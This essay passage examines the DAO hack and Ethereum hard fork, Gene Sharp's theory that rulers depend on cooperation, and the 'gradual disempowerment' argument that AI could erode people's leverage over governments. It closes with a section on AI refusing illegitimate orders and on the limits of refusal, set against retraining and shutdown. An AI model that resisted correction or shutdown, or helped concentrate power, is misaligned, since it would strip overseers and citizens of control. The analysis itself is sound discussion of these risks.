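Uniform enforcement might even expose bad laws faster. Ulysses Grant argued in his 1869 inaugural address that strict enforcement is the most effective way to get a bad law repealed. If the police arrested senators' children for marijuana as often as anyone else's, the law might not last long. But this works only for rules that powerful people are subject to. Few of Robodebt's victims had any influence over the ministers responsible, and the scheme lasted for years.

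The fairness argument is also only a reason to catch everyone who breaks a rule, or to catch people at random. Both leave people free to break the rule and accept the penalty, so making a breach impossible needs a further justification. A rule against flying drones near a runway is a good candidate, because a collision could kill hundreds of people and a hobbyist hardly ever has a good reason to fly there.

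For many other rules, an override that leaves a record would be better. Some hospital systems restrict access to sensitive patient files but let a doctor "break the glass" in an emergency by giving a reason, which managers can check later. A doctor with an unconscious patient can act at once. If half the staff on a ward override the restriction every week, managers also learn that there is a problem with either the rule or the staff.

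### The DAO: rewriting a rule that enforced itself

In 2016 a group of people had to decide what to do when software they had chosen to put in charge of their money went wrong. The software ran on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers keep in common so that no single owner can alter it. Ethereum runs "smart contracts", programs that hold money and pay it out automatically. One of these was The DAO (short for decentralised autonomous organisation), a venture capital fund with no managers that raised more than $150 million that May. According to Morris (2016), in *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million*, the fund told investors on its website that no other document could add to or change the terms in its code.

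Emin Gün Sirer, then a computer scientist at Cornell University, and two colleagues publicly called for a moratorium on the fund. Three weeks later someone began to drain it. In *Ten years after Ethereum’s DAO disaster, it’s time to try again*, Sirer (2026) compares the flaw the attacker used to a cash machine that hands over money before it updates the balance. The attacker kept withdrawing before the balance was updated and took about $60 million in ether, Ethereum's currency.

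The code had allowed every step the attacker took. In an open letter, someone claiming to be the attacker called the flaw a feature, said the ether was "rightfully claimed" and described any attempt to take it back as a seizure. This argument was hard to rebut under the fund's own terms.

The code also gave the investors some time by holding the ether in a new account for about 27 days before the attacker could withdraw it. In *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*, Ethereum's creator, Vitalik Buterin (2016), announced a proposal to freeze the ether without reversing any transaction. A week later, *DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016) described a community still debating whether there was a problem and how to fix it. Developers abandoned the freeze after finding that it would leave the network open to attack. Meanwhile, according to Fortune (2016), a group of friendly hackers tried in effect to steal the money back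 and partly succeeded.

That left a "hard fork", a change to the rules of Ethereum itself. Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork* on July 15 that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor any other single body could make the decision. The foundation let an online vote set the default in its main software. The vote counted ether rather than people, so larger holders had more say. The deadline fell only about a day after Wilcke's post, judging by the block numbers in it. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* put support at 87%.

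On July 20 the new software moved about 12 million ether, including the attacker's, into a contract that let investors withdraw their money, a one-off transfer that the old rules did not allow. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that roughly 85% of miners, whose computers add entries to the ledger, adopted the change.

A minority refused and kept running the original ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker still had the ether. In their declaration of independence, they adopted "code is law" as a principle, called the vote unrepresentative and promised to resist the "tyranny of the majority" (Ethereum Classic, 2016). Lessig had used the same idea to warn that the public should have a say in the code, but the minority used it to argue that no majority should. Ethereum Classic still exists, though Sirer puts its market value at far less than 1% of Ethereum's.

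Few groups could have been more committed to machine rules than Ethereum's users, but most of those who took part overrode the rules within five weeks. They may have acted out of self-interest more than principle. According to Sirer, the attacker's wallet held 5% of all ether and another 10% was at risk, so even people who hadn't invested in The DAO had reason to worry. The episode suggests that people who agree to be bound by code are often agreeing to what they expect the code to do.

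The override was possible only because the users controlled the system together. Developers had to write the change and miners had to run it, and they had time only because of the 27-day delay. People governed by a state's software have no such control. A taxpayer, for example, can't refuse an update to the tax office's software. Users who disliked the fork could also keep using the original version of Ethereum, but a country can't easily run two tax codes and let each citizen choose.

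Buterin seems to have drawn a similar lesson at the time. He advised developers not to put more than about $10 million into a contract until they had better tools, unless a community could easily change the system by consensus.

### Why rulers need people to cooperate

People who don't control a government may still be able to stop it by refusing to work for it. The American political scientist Gene Sharp argued in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) that rulers have little power of their own because they depend on other people to collect taxes, run the railways, keep records and carry weapons. If enough of those people stop, the ruler's orders have no effect.

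In the Kapp Putsch of March 1920, for example, nationalist troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Workers held a general strike, many civil servants refused to take orders from him, and the central bank wouldn't give him money. Kapp had the soldiers, but he gave up after four days.

Sharp's theory works less well when a ruler doesn't need the people who are refusing. A government that wants to drive out a minority won't mind much if that minority goes on strike. Oil revenue can replace taxes, and foreign troops can replace a disloyal army. How effective a refusal is therefore depends on how hard it is to replace the people refusing, and AI could make many of them much easier to replace.

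### Losing that leverage without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose their influence over society through many small and mostly sensible decisions to use AI. Their argument also covers the economy and culture. Applied to the state, it goes roughly like this:

1. Governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
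2. AI will become able to do most of this work better or more cheaply.
3. Competition will push governments to let it.
4. A government that needs people less has less to lose when they refuse to cooperate.
5. Elections, laws and markets won't make up for this, because the same changes weaken them.
6. People could therefore lose their influence for good, without anyone seizing power.

The evidence for the first premise is historical. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens' taxes less and are often less responsive to them. *Position* (2026) makes the same comparison but says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the state has spent oil money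 on jobs and services for citizens while giving them little say. These two countries illustrate the argument better than poor ones would, because they show that people can be comfortable and still have little influence.

Norway is a partial counterexample. It has a lot of oil and is still one of the most democratic countries in the world, probably because its democratic institutions were well established before it found any. That suggests countries could protect themselves by acting before AI replaces much of the workforce.

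The second premise is a forecast. AI has advanced quickly since Kulveit and colleagues published their paper in January 2025, but replacing police officers and soldiers would also require machines that can do physical work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while society changes around it. A country in serious disorder might not be able to keep its chip factories running.

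On the third premise, Kulveit and colleagues expect that countries which keep people in charge of defence or regulation will fall behind those that don't. Governments would also have a less respectable motive for replacing officials with AI, since officials can form rival power bases or refuse an order on grounds of conscience, and AI that the government successfully controlled would do neither.

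The fourth premise bears most directly on refusal. Automation would concentrate the power to refuse in fewer people before removing it altogether. Suppose a tax office employs 10,000 people, and 3,000 of them refuse to collect a tax they consider unjust. The government then has a serious problem. If software does the work and 200 engineers maintain it, the other 9,800 people can no longer obstruct anything. The engineers still can, and a dozen of them might be able to stop the whole system, but a government can watch, reward and replace 200 people much more easily than 10,000.

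Soldiers can also refuse orders. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead troops against the protesters in Beijing. Other commanders went in without him, so such refusals are an unreliable safeguard, but a government that relies on soldiers has to consider that too many of them might refuse. A government with autonomous weapons would not have to, and Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance might let it stop protests before they began.

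### Would ownership, votes and laws be enough?

An obvious answer is that people would still own the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if human labour became worthless, income would flow to the human owners of capital, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned for themselves. The essay predicts that power will become concentrated in a few people rather than pass out of human hands, and guesses that humans losing power entirely is about ten times less likely if AI does what its users want. The leaders of a few powerful countries and companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control.

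This is a strong objection to the claim that *everyone* would lose influence, but it isn't much comfort to people who own little. Ownership also may not protect owners indefinitely. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which had most of the wealth at the start of the Industrial Revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

Taxing AI and sharing out the proceeds would help people live, but it might not restore their leverage. *Position* urges governments to pass such a tax early, before they lose the incentive. The tax would also give the state a large income that didn't depend on its citizens' work, a feature of oil states that the paper warns about. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people who had lost their economic power would then depend entirely on the state continuing to act in their interests.

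Votes and laws are a better defence, since neither requires a citizen to be economically useful. Pensioners vote, and governments try hard to please them. But an election removes a president only if officials, judges and soldiers act on the result. If software did their jobs, the result would take effect only if whoever controlled the software respected it. This makes legal control of government AI more important than the right to vote alone, and is a reason to divide that control between institutions that don't answer to the same person.

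Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) questions whether people were ever in control. An individual has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, but societies hardly ever unite that way. According to the post, rivalry between countries, companies and AI systems will probably keep protecting people, and there is no good argument that AIs would collude against them. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on collusion, however. If ten rival governments each automated their armies to keep up with the others, citizens in all ten would have less leverage. Rivalry would still help people who could move to a better-run country or buy from a company that treated them better.

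People might also notice the problem and correct it in time. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow process gives people time to understand it, with AI to help them. But *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how they could lose the ability to correct it. Human deliberation starts to look slow and expensive, so institutions delegate more, people get out of practice, and eventually nobody is able to contest the machine's decisions. Each step is plausible, but the paper treats the process as nearly automatic, when a legislature could interrupt it, for example by paying for human experts it doesn't strictly need. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more careful, noting that dependence need not lead to disempowerment and counting disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic way to restore their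 influence.

Physical control is the most basic of these ways back. People still run the power stations, data centres and chip factories, and could in principle switch the machines off. Plymouth's police chief did this on a small scale by unplugging the town's number-plate cameras, which the town could manage without. A country whose hospitals, wages and food deliveries all ran on the same AI would hurt itself badly by unplugging it, so the threat would be much less credible unless people had something to fall back on, as they would also need when recalling a rule-making AI.

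### Could the machine refuse instead?

Another possible safeguard is to design the AI to refuse illegitimate orders. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells it not to help concentrate power illegitimately even if Anthropic asks, according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*. If AIs serving as officials and soldiers behaved this way, a would-be dictator would face resistance similar to that of the civil servants who refused to work for Kapp.

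The likeness is limited, because Anthropic also wants to be able to correct Claude. The constitution lets Claude decline to take part as a "conscientious objector", but Claude may not lie, sabotage its work or otherwise resist when the people properly responsible for it want to retrain it or shut it down. Anthropic has a good reason for this, since a model with mistaken values might be just as sure that it was right. But the safeguard then lasts only as long as the people who control the training want to keep it. A dictator who took over the company would not count as a legitimate authority under the constitution, but could train a new model without a constitution.

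People also decide separately whether to refuse an order. One of Kapp's officials could refuse while another gave in, and the putsch failed because enough of them refused. Thousands of copies of one model would probably judge an order the same way. If that judgement were right, no dictator could win them over one at a time, but if it were wrong, there might be nobody to disagree.
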